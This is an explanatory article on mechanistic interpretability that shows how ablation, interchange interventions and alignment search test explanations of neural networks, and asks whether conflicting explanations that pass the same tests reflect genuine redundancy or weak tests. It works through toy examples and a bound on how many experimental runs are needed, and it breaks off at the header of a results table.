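# When several explanations of one neural network pass the same tests: several real mechanisms or weak causal tests?

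## Circuits, algorithms and the tests they have to pass

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the computation that results. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs are good, without labeling what the weights do. A researcher who wants to know how a network adds numbers, or how it picks the right name to finish a sentence, has to propose an explanation, then change a value inside the running network and see whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is true. These experiments have an advantage over most in science because a network is a closed system in which the experimenter can observe and set every internal quantity, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Even so, researchers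 have found networks for which several contradictory explanations pass the same tests. How that can happen depends on what an explanation consists of and what each test does.

### Networks as graphs, explanations as two claims

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from earlier units, combines them using its weights, and passes on a result, called its activation. Researchers treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are components, and an edge runs from one component to another if the first one's activation enters the second one's calculation. Researchers can choose single neurons or larger blocks as the components. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the usual blocks are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information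 at each position. Every block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which all later blocks take as input, so an edge can link a head in the first layer directly to one in the last.

A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that a researcher proposes as the cause of a given behaviour. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The paper attributes this to 26 attention heads that together collect the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. A circuit is a hypothesis about the mechanism, which is the causal process inside the network that produces the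 behaviour. The proposed circuit may match the mechanism only in part.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide an explanation into a "what", the algorithm that the network runs, and a "where", the parts of the network that run it. In the name example, the "what" is the three-step procedure and the "where" is the 26 heads, each with its assigned role. They count two explanations as conflicting if they address the same behaviour at the same level of description but differ in the algorithm or its location, so a coarse and a detailed explanation of one process do not conflict.

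Inputs and outputs alone often cannot show which algorithm a network uses. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a network on a logic task whose answer is "(a and b) or c". The formula "(a or c) and (b or c)" gives the same answer for all eight combinations of a, b and c. The two formulas differ only in their intermediate values, such as "a and b", which only the first computes. To find out which formula a network uses, a researcher has to intervene on its internals.

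### Two routes to an explanation

One approach finds which parts of a network produce a behaviour before working out what those parts do. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. The researcher picks a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a measure of success, decides how finely to divide the network, removes as many components and connections as possible without losing the behaviour, and then interprets what remains. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the removal. It works backwards from the output, replaces the activation on one edge at a time with its value on a prompt where the behaviour is absent, and deletes the edge if the network's predictions change by less than a threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above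 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already found. However, the researcher has to choose the threshold and the order in which ACDC visits the edges, and in one of the paper's cases the order changed the result.

The other route starts with the "what". In the three stages that Geiger, Lu and colleagues describe, the researcher writes down a candidate algorithm with named intermediate variables, searches the network's activations for places that might hold those variables, and tests each place by experiment. The researcher needs a good guess at the algorithm before starting, and Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to try.

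Researchers test circuits mainly by ablation and proposed algorithms mainly by interchange interventions.

### Ablation

Ablating a component means removing its contribution and running the rest of the network. Later components still need an input from it, so the experimenter has to replace its output with something else, and there are three common choices.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026), and later components may depend on the usual level of a signal. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the component's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. If a head outputs a name, averaging removes the information about which name it was but keeps the information that it was a name. For the reference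 set, they used sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input. Conmy and colleagues prefer it because more interpretability projects have used it, and they cite Chan and colleagues' (2022) argument that zeros and averages both take the network too far from activations that can actually occur. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* uses the same operation to test a hypothesis: it lists the activations that can be resampled without affecting the behaviour if the hypothesis is right, then resamples them. But resampling removes only the information that differs between the two inputs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of running a prompt about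 Angela Merkel's country with activations from a prompt about Joe Biden's. The swap exposes the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it does not affect components that register "political leader" or "the answer is a country", since both prompts share those features.

The choice of ablation rule sometimes makes no difference to the result. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a study of how language models pick up an off-by-one version of addition, zero ablation, mean ablation and an input-specific replacement of the same heads all cut accuracy on the altered task to 0%. In other cases the result depends on the rule, so a circuit's score means little unless the rule is reported with it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used replacement activations from corrupted prompts to evaluate circuits for completing a computer program's documentation. Under mean ablation,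 the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

The same operation answers two different questions, depending on which side of the circuit it hits. If the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit and the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. If the experimenter ablates the circuit itself, leaves the rest running, and the behaviour fails, the circuit is necessary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, express both as shares of the intact network's average performance F on the task:

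$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{F(\text{all but the circuit ablated})}{F(\text{intact})} \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{F(\text{circuit ablated})}{F(\text{intact})}$$

Wang and colleagues measured performance as the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong name. The gap was 3.56 in the intact model, and their circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, reproducing 87% of the gap. Few circuits meet both criteria perfectly. Barez and colleagues say circuits usually explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, so researchers have to judge how much is enough to pass.

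Two toy circuits from Heimersheim and Nanda show why both tests are needed. Suppose a component C fires only if A and B both fire. Ablating either one breaks the behaviour, so each is necessary, but neither is sufficient alone. Now suppose C fires if A or B fires. Ablating just one changes nothing because the other still makes C fire, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Wang and colleagues describe the same arrangement with two whole sub-circuits in parallel. A researcher who finds only one of them has a circuit that passes the sufficiency test but leaves out the other. To catch such omissions, Wang and colleagues proposed a further check, completeness, which tests whether the circuit and the full network still perform alike when the same parts are removed from both. The number of possible removals doubles with every component, so researchers can try only a sample of them in a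 large circuit.

Researchers also use "sufficient" in a looser sense, to mean that copying a single activation from a normal run into a corrupted one restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a component late in the network may pass this test because its activation already contains the results of earlier components' computation. Passing shows that the relevant information goes through that component, but the earlier components may still be necessary.

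### Interchange interventions

Ablation shows that a component matters. To support a claim about an algorithm, researchers also need to know what the component's activation represents, and ablation reveals less about that. An interchange intervention tests this directly by giving the component the value it would have had on a different input and checking whether the output changes to the answer the algorithm predicts.

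Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum at some location L, and then adds z. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and records the activation at L, then runs it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and overwrites the activation at L with the recorded one. If L holds x + y, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The base alone gives 6 and the source alone gives 15, so 12 is hard to get by accident.

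Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which network and algorithm agree. For an algorithm A with a variable V, a network N, a set of activations H that supposedly holds V, and n possible inputs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb{1}\big[\,A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = N_{H \leftarrow H(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

where b is the base, s is the source, the arrow marks the overwritten value, and the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they do not. With large input sets researchers sample the pairs.

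*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden units, h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
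|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The network gets every case right. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in a variable V₁ and the second in V₂, then outputs "V₁ and V₂". The first guess is that h₁ holds V₁. With (0, 1) as base and (1, 1) as source, V₁ becomes 1 in the algorithm while V₂ stays at 1, so the predicted output is "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, so the total is −0.26 and the output is "false". The four inputs make 16 pairs of base and source, and the algorithm and network agree on the other 15, so the IIA is 15/16, or about 0.94.

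### Alignment maps and the search for them

The failed pair counts against the algorithm only if h₁ was the right place to look. An explanation's alignment map specifies, for each variable of the algorithm, which part or direction of the activations stands for that variable, and which activation values correspond to which values of the variable. In the small network the map was wrong. The two hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20°, so each unit mixes both inputs. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20° gives new coordinates y₁ and y₂ that equal x₁ and x₂ exactly. If the experimenter swaps y₁ instead of h₁ in the failed pair and then rotates the result forward again, the hidden units have the values 0.60 and 1.28, the same as for the input (1, 1), and the answer is "true". All 16 pairs now match, so the IIA rises from 0.94 to 1 with no change to the network or the algorithm.

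In larger networks a variable is commonly spread over many neurons that also help encode other variables, so nobody can find the right rotation by inspection. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns the rotation. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions the variable may occupy. For each pair of base and source, the procedure rotates both sets of activations with the same matrix, copies the chosen dimensions from source to base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the matrix by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's weights stay frozen. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later version that also learns how many dimensions to give each variable.

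Learning a rotation can work much better than searching among individual neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network to compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm first decides whether each pair matches. For this algorithm, the best alignment found by a brute-force search over groups of neurons had an IIA of 0.60, while the learned rotation reached 1.00. For a rival algorithm, whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, the best learned rotation reached only 0.55, close to chance, so a candidate can fail the test. But the search maximises the same score that later serves as evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends a good deal on how much freedom the map has.

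Several incompatible explanations of one network can get perfect scores, even on tests this detailed. Méloux and colleagues found this in networks small enough for a near-exhaustive search, trained on simple logic functions such as "exactly one of the two inputs is true". Several different circuits in one network reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit could be consistently read as several different sets of logic gates. When the search started from algorithms instead of circuits, more than one algorithm reached an IIA of 1, and a single algorithm could reach it at several places in the same network. Méloux and colleagues define these explanations as incompatible because they attribute the same behaviour to different intermediate steps or to different parts. Either such a network computes the function in more than one way at once, or some of the explanations with perfect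 scores are false.

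## The two readings and what each predicts

A network that computes a function in more than one way at once is degenerate, meaning that structurally different parts of it can each perform that function. Explanations that point to different parts may then each be right about what their part can do. If the test is weak instead, at least one explanation is false, and it passes because the test's interventions, inputs or pass mark do not distinguish it from the true one.

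He, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe weak tests in general terms in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. An experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism only if its interventions would give measurably different results for that mechanism and for the closest mechanism that makes the claim false. If the results would be the same, repeating the experiment does not help. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats it as a structural feature of reasoning from finite evidence rather than a failure of method. That seems right, but researchers can usually gather more evidence by running another intervention, so a particular case of underdetermination need not last.

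Both readings can apply to the same network, which could contain two real mechanisms and also have dozens of false explanations that pass the same test. Researchers therefore have to choose between the readings for each pair of explanations, as two very small networks illustrate.

### Two units that copy the same bit

Suppose a network has one input bit, x, and two hidden units, a and b, that each copy x. The output is 1 when a + b − 0.5 is above 0, and 0 otherwise, so it always equals x. Setting either hidden unit to zero leaves the output unchanged, because the other unit still brings the total to 0.5 when x is 1. Setting both to zero keeps the total at −0.5, so the network always outputs 0.

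If a carries x to the output, then an interchange intervention, which overwrites a with its value from a source input, should make the output equal the source's x.

| x in base | x in source | Predicted output | Output after swapping a | Output after swapping a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping only unit a gives the predicted output in 3 of 4 pairs, and swapping both a and b gives it in all 4. Swapping only a fails when the base is 1 and the source is 0, because b still holds the base's 1. For comparison, swapping a unit that has no influence on the output would give the predicted output in 2 of 4 pairs.

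In this network, "a suffices" and "b suffices" are both true, and "only a is used" is false. Méloux and colleagues' definition would count the two explanations as incompatible, but they conflict only if they are stated as "only a is used" and "only b is used". A circuit diagram does not show whether its author means that its parts suffice or that they are the only ones used.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this case to overdetermination, an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Most intervention methods assume that an effect would not have happened without its cause. When two people throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks shatter it, neither throw meets that condition, since the bottle would have broken anyway. Similarly, when either of two components is enough to produce an effect, a researcher who ablates one component at a time will miss both causes.

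The direction of the swap also matters. Noising copies a value from a corrupted run into a normal one, and denoising copies a normal value into a corrupted run. If x = 1 is the normal input, noising a has no effect, but denoising a restores the output. The same holds for Heimersheim and Nanda's toy OR circuit. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that noising cannot recover all the branches of such an OR gate and note that most discovery methods rely on noising. In their analysis, greedy methods such as ACDC keep only some of the branches, and methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients keep none.

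They also show that the smallest circuit that best reproduces the network's behaviour needs only one branch from each OR gate, and it can be any branch. A network with ten independent two-branch OR gates therefore has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally small and equally faithful circuits, and preferring the simplest circuit does not narrow them down. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where a symmetry of the model exchanges two minimal explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can favour one over the other. The same is true of the copying network, because exchanging a and b leaves it unchanged.

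Even here, a can look unnecessary under zero ablation but necessary under mean ablation. If x is 1 on 60% of inputs, the average of a is 0.6. Replacing a with this average when x is 0 gives a total of 0.6 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the output wrongly becomes 1.

The network has a different kind of degeneracy if b copies x only when a is 0. In the intact network b is then always 0, but it takes over if an experimenter sets a to 0. As before, removing either unit changes nothing and removing both breaks the network, but "only a is used" is now true of the intact network. Swapping b between runs reveals the difference. Since b is always 0 in normal runs, the swap changes nothing, and the result matches the prediction in only 2 of 4 pairs, compared with 3 of 4 in the original network.

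Philosophers call this arrangement preemption, and Mueller gives the backup heads in GPT-2 small as an example. A part that can do a job after the network is damaged may therefore have no role in the mechanism that normally does it. In 2024 Mueller noted that researchers had observed preemption in large language models but had not yet shown simultaneous overdetermination. Mueller also suspected that parallel causes in networks more often add up than duplicate each other.

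### Degeneracy and redundancy in biology

The word "degeneracy" comes from biology, where Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished it from redundancy in a 2001 paper. Redundant parts are interchangeable copies, while degenerate parts differ but can produce the same output. *Networked buffering*, a paper on robustness in complex systems, adds that they do so only under some conditions. In the first network, a and b are redundant because they are identical in every situation. They would be degenerate if b responded to either x or a second input, y. Nothing would change while y is 0, but when x is 0 and y is 1, a alone would give an output of 0 and b alone would give 1.

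Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed measures of both properties in 1999. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, restate them for the control of movement. Redundancy is the information that the parts carry about the output when counted one by one, minus the information they carry together:

$$R = \sum_i I(X_i; O) - I(X; O)$$

Here I is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the output O from knowing the state of a part or the whole system. In the copying network, if x is 0 and 1 equally often, each unit carries one bit and the pair also carries one bit, so R = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. This calculation uses ordinary observation, but the 1999 measures inject noise into chosen parts because mutual information alone does not show which way causation runs. The degeneracy measure repeats the comparison for groups of every size to find parts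 whose effects overlap in the system as a whole but are partly independent in small groups.

Paclet and Duprat argue that observation in a single context cannot separate redundancy from degeneracy, however many solutions a researcher finds. They discuss a study in which Prinz and colleagues simulated about twenty million versions of a rhythm-generating circuit in crustaceans. About 2% met all fifteen criteria from biological recordings, and their connection strengths ranged over two orders of magnitude. But the study simulated each version under only one condition, so it could not show whether the successful versions would behave alike under others.

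A later experiment by Powell and colleagues did change the conditions. In another crab circuit, stimulating a neuron and applying a peptide produce similar rhythms through different mechanisms. A hormone made the two rhythms diverge, although it acted on the same current in the same neuron in both cases. Sensory input affected both rhythms in much the same way, so an experimenter who tested only sensory input would have missed the difference. Paclet and Duprat conclude that degeneracy is a relation between a system, an output and a perturbation. Anyone who claims that a neural network is degenerate has to specify all three.

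Biologists also use the word for a separate case, in which different individuals reach the same result in different ways. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to perfect accuracy on the same task. They found that the smallest set of units carrying the answer had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks differed from each other, but each could still have just one mechanism.

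### A false explanation with a perfect score

A network that computes (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃ from three true-or-false inputs can illustrate the weak-test reading. By construction, one of its hidden units holds o₁. A researcher working from the equivalent formula (o₁ OR o₃) AND (o₂ OR o₃) falsely claims that this unit holds (o₁ OR o₃).

Suppose the researcher uses only inputs where o₃ is 0. There are four such inputs, which make 16 pairs of base and source. The claim passes all 16, because (o₁ OR o₃) equals o₁ when o₃ is 0. The explanation is wrong only as a claim about the network in general.

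Using all eight inputs gives 64 pairs, and the claim matches the network in 52.

| o₃ in base | o₃ in source | Pairs | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

The researcher's formula fails, for example, when all three inputs are 1 in the base and 0 in the source. The swap sets the unit to 0, so the formula predicts 0 AND (1 OR 1), which is 0. But the network still outputs 1 because o₃ is 1 in the base. The true claim, that the unit holds o₁, matches the network's output in all 64 pairs.

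All 12 failures are in pairs where o₃ differs between base and source. A researcher who paired only inputs with the same o₃ would therefore get 32 out of 32, even if the pairs included every possible input. Matching inputs this way is common and sensible in controlled experiments because it holds everything constant except the variable of interest, but here it removes the pairs that would expose the error.

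The pass mark can also hide the error. Even with every pair included, the false claim scores 52 out of 64, or 81%, so a researcher who accepts anything above 80% would accept it. That is only four pairs more than the researcher would get by swapping a unit that has no effect on anything. The output would still match the same formula's predictions in 48 of 64 pairs, or 75%, because many swaps should leave the answer unchanged.

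Li and colleagues found a similar problem in a network trained on this formula. On inputs where (o₁ AND o₂) was false, a feature that tracked only o₃ looked like the full answer.

### Where the predictions differ

Researchers know the mechanism in both small networks in advance, but in a trained language model they have to infer which reading applies by testing the competing explanations further.

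| Further test | If the network is degenerate | If the test was weak |
|---|---|---|
| More kinds of intervention | "This part suffices" stays true of several parts; "only this part is used" may fail | False explanations fail once an intervention separates them from the true one |
| Joint ablation | Removing either candidate leaves the behaviour intact; removing both breaks it | Removing the real mechanism is enough to break the behaviour; removing the false candidate adds nothing |
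| Negative control | The explanation fails where the claimed mechanism is absent | The explanation passes there too |
| New inputs | Redundant parts keep behaving alike; degenerate parts may diverge | The false explanation fails on inputs that separate it from the true one |

If adding interventions rules out all but one explanation, the earlier tests were weak, but if several survive, that does not yet show degeneracy, because the new interventions may have the same blind spot as the old ones. In the logic example, testing a thousand more pairs with matching o₃ would not refute the false claim.

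Joint ablation gives more direct evidence of degeneracy, but it works only when the explanations concern different parts of the network. In the logic example, both explanations concern the same unit, so there is no second candidate to remove. The same is true of the small networks in which Méloux and colleagues read one circuit as several sets of logic gates. Two conflicting accounts of the same gates cannot both be true, even if the network has spare copies elsewhere.

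Joint ablation also becomes harder to interpret with more than two candidates. If a network with two candidate parts still works after losing one, the other must be sufficient, but with 21 candidates the same result shows only that the remaining 20 are sufficient together. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, ablated 21 attention heads in Qwen-VL 7B that promote an answer from prior knowledge when it conflicts with the picture. In 85.5% of the examples where removing the whole group changed the answer, removing any single head did not. Yet across the models studied, single-head ablations reduced the prior answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points. This looks more like many partial contributions adding up than like 21 mechanisms that could each produce the answer alone. In another model, PaliGemma 3B, a single head accounted for 60.3% of the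 group's effect.

So a researcher who suspects degeneracy should also test whether each candidate is sufficient with the others removed. It also helps to look at a continuous score as well as the final answer. Chen and colleagues call contributions that sum an "ADDER gate", as opposed to an OR gate, where one input is enough. A network can fit both descriptions, as the copying network does. When x is 1, removing one unit lowers the network's total from 1.5 to 0.5, so the units add, but the output rule makes either one enough.

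Negative controls mainly show how good the test is. The logic network is a negative control for the claim that some unit holds (o₁ OR o₃), since nothing in it does. On a test restricted to inputs with o₃ at 0, that claim still scores 16 out of 16, so the test fails the control. But the control has to be demanding. On the same inputs, swapping a unit that has no effect gives a match in only 12 of 16 pairs, so a researcher who tried only that control might wrongly trust the test.

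The two readings are easiest to confuse when explanations are tested on new inputs. Mueller imagines a neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a model predict country names. Their effects may be almost the same on a narrow set of questions but diverge on a broader set, as degenerate parts should. But the false claim that both neurons detect geographical terms would also pass on the narrow set and fail on the broader one. The divergence alone therefore does not show whether there were two working mechanisms on the original inputs. To find out, the researcher has to remove one neuron on those inputs and see whether the other sustains the behaviour.

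The two problems can also occur together. In the copying network, ablating one unit at a time supports the false claim that neither unit matters. Single ablations are a weak test of that claim because the network has a spare copy.

### Search noise, mixed inputs and duplicate descriptions

Disagreements between explanations can look similar to these cases but have other causes, such as search noise, the variation in which circuit a discovery method returns because of its data sample, settings or random seed. The circuits may share the parts that perform the task and differ only in extra ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports this pattern for a text-copying task, where the connections that appeared in most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of full circuit accuracy in all but the smallest model. Under degeneracy, two circuits could each work without the parts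 that belong only to the other, and the parts they share might not be sufficient for the task. Variation between runs alone cannot distinguish search noise from degeneracy, because a search that keeps an arbitrary branch of each OR gate will also return different circuits.

A network may also use different mechanisms on different inputs. Suppose unit a copies x when a flag is 0, unit b copies x when the flag is 1, and each stays at 0 otherwise. A researcher who tests only inputs with the flag at 0 finds a, and one who tests only inputs with the flag at 1 finds b. Both are right about the inputs they tested, but neither unit can replace the other, so removing a breaks the network whenever the flag is 0 and x is 1.

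A researcher who sees only a circuit's scores could easily mistake such a mixture for one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first looked for separate circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for addition and for recalling which object is in which box. On their scale, 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a baseline with the whole circuit ablated. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes. The box circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. They then ran the search on an equal mixture of the two tasks and got one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both of the single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit.

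The same thing may happen within what people consider one task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared circuits across 136 pairs of variants in three models. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The 7 pairs are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms. A one-way result could mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that the two partly overlap. The differences could also be large within a single template. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score of a circuit for recalling the first object in a list fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth.

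Finally, two explanations may be the same explanation in different words. If one researcher writes that a unit holds o₁ and another that it holds NOT o₁, with the meanings of high and low activation reversed, they disagree only about labels. Méloux and colleagues excluded such relabelling from their counts. A change of basis can also make one explanation look like two, since the rotated coordinates of a pair of neurons contain the same information as the original ones.

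*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. By this criterion, the o₁ and NOT o₁ descriptions are equivalent, but the two logic formulas are not. The formulas always give the same answer, but the network in the example implements only one of them.

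Sun and Toneva apply the idea without first interpreting the models, by measuring how well linear transformations map one model's internal representations onto another's. They tried this on hand-built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four of the transformers' six algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. With 100 variants of each algorithm, the average similarity score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. This is encouraging, but the method compares separate models and would need adapting to compare two explanations of the same model.

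The number of mechanisms also depends on the level of description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that no single level is uniquely mechanistic, and the copying network supports this. Its two units always hold the same value, so they can also be described as one direction in activation space, a + b. Swapping the activation along that direction matches the prediction in all 4 pairs. Distributed alignment search could therefore return one perfect location for x, while ablating individual units shows that either unit is enough. These results are compatible, but a researcher who counts the network's mechanisms needs to specify whether they are counting units or directions.

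## Theory: what a finite set of interventions can settle

If an experiment gives different results for a false explanation and for the truth, the size of the difference determines how many runs a researcher needs to tell the two apart. To measure that difference, He and colleagues use one number, the information distance, which depends on the claim and on the interventions the experimenter can make.

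### The distance to the nearest rival

The theory treats a mechanism θ as a set of probabilities: given a starting state and an intervention, how likely is each outcome? A claim, such as "some pair of attention heads carries the answer", is true of some mechanisms and false of others. Call the mechanisms that make it false its rivals, and the set of them H. The experimenter has a list of actions, each of which sets some internal values, runs the system and records chosen activations or outputs. The information distance is

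$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\; \inf_{\theta' \in \overline{H}}\; \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_{\theta} \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence, in nats, that one run of action a gives for the true mechanism θ over the rival θ′. Evidence from separate runs adds up, and 3 nats correspond to odds of about 20 to 1. The weights w are the shares of runs that go to each action, and which rival is hardest to exclude depends on them. D* is the average evidence per run against the hardest rival when the weights are chosen to make that evidence as large as possible.

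A certificate, in the paper's terms, is a rule that asserts a claim once the evidence is strong enough, and that asserts a false claim with probability at most α. If D* is zero, every certificate asserts the claim with probability at most α even when it is true, however many runs the researcher adds. If D* is above zero, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim in the end needs, on average, at least

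$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

runs. At α = 0.05 the numerator is ln 20, or about 3 nats, so the bound is the total evidence required divided by the evidence per run.

Suppose a logic network computes (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃, and a random fault flips its output in 5% of runs. The claim is that a certain unit holds o₁, and the only rival is a network in which that unit holds (o₁ OR o₃). The two networks respond differently to a swap in only 12 of the 64 pairs, and o₃ differs in all 12, so an experiment limited to pairs with equal o₃ has D* = 0. On each of the 12, the output has a 95% chance of being "true" in one network and a 5% chance in the other, so a run gives an average of 0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.95) = 2.65 nats of evidence. An experimenter who uses only those pairs therefore needs at least 3.0/2.65, or 1.1, runs on average. Drawing from all 64 pairs at random gives 12/64 as much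 evidence per run, which raises the minimum to about 6 runs on average.

The proof assumes finitely many actions and outcomes, a nonzero chance of every outcome under every mechanism, and probabilities that vary continuously with the mechanism. In the language-model experiments, the randomness comes from sampling prompts. The distance D* also depends on which rival explanations the researcher considers, so a large D* gives no protection against an explanation outside that set.

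### Weak tests and degeneracy in these terms

A test is weak for a claim if D* is zero under the interventions it uses but above zero under a richer set. For example, the test of the logic network is weak when it is restricted to pairs with equal o₃, and removing the restriction fixes this.

In the degenerate network, by contrast, where units a and b both copy x, a researcher who can ablate either unit can certify that each suffices on its own, and no richer set of interventions will overturn either claim. The researcher has at most a 5% chance of certifying the false claim that only a is used.

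To establish degeneracy, the two sufficiency claims must specify that each part suffices while the other is ablated. Suppose a copies x, b copies a, and only b drives the output. An interchange intervention on either unit then changes the output exactly as changing x would, so a researcher could certify that each unit carries x, although the network has a single chain. With b ablated, however, a fails the sufficiency test because it affects the output only through b.

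### Two systems with the same behaviour

Inputs and outputs alone can leave D* at exactly zero. He and colleagues built two noisy systems of four on-off units to show this. In the first, which is recurrent, each unit should turn on if an odd number of the other three are on, and it follows this rule 78–85% of the time, depending on the unit. The second is a chain in which the first unit is on or off with equal probability and each later unit correctly copies the one before it about 70% of the time.

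The experimenter sets the first unit to an input value and reads an output two steps later. In the recurrent network, the input reaches the output through all three other units. The starting value of each of those units enters the calculation twice and cancels out. In the chain, the input passes through two copying steps. In both systems, the output equals the input with probability 0.578 from every starting state.

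Yet the recurrent network and the chain are organised differently inside. Integrated information measures how much of a system's causal influence on itself is lost when the system is cut into parts in the least damaging way. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. The measure comes from a contested theory of consciousness, but it matters here only because systems that behave the same can have different values of it. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right system after about 17 runs, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four runs. The match is also specific to the two-step delay, since the outputs differ after one step or three.

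Partial access to the internals can leave the same kind of gap. In a five-unit network of the same recurrent type, suppose the experimenter can record only three units. Each of the two hidden units has a fidelity, which is 0 if it ignores its inputs and 1 if it never makes a mistake. He and colleagues prove that recordings of the visible units depend only on the product of the hidden fidelities. Hidden units with fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 therefore produce the same recordings as hidden units with 0.50 and 0.64, however long the experimenter watches. The experimenter can tell the two pairs apart by setting one hidden unit once and reading the visible units a step later. The probabilities of some outcomes then differ between the pairs, but only by up to 1.8 percentage points, so detecting the difference takes many runs.

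### How many heads carry the answer

He and colleagues define circuit size as the number of components in the smallest set whose success rate under interchange interventions exceeds a pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.9, the circuit sizes in their 30 recurrent networks are two, three and four units. The networks track whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones, and each has only six hidden units, few enough to measure every subset.

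They ran the same test on the name task from Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small, using pairs of prompts that differ only in which name occurs twice. They tested OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture, which were all trained with one recipe but different random seeds. All six models got at least 98.9% of the prompts right.

| Model | Best pair of heads | Best three heads | Circuit size at 0.9 | Median runs to certify it as an upper limit |
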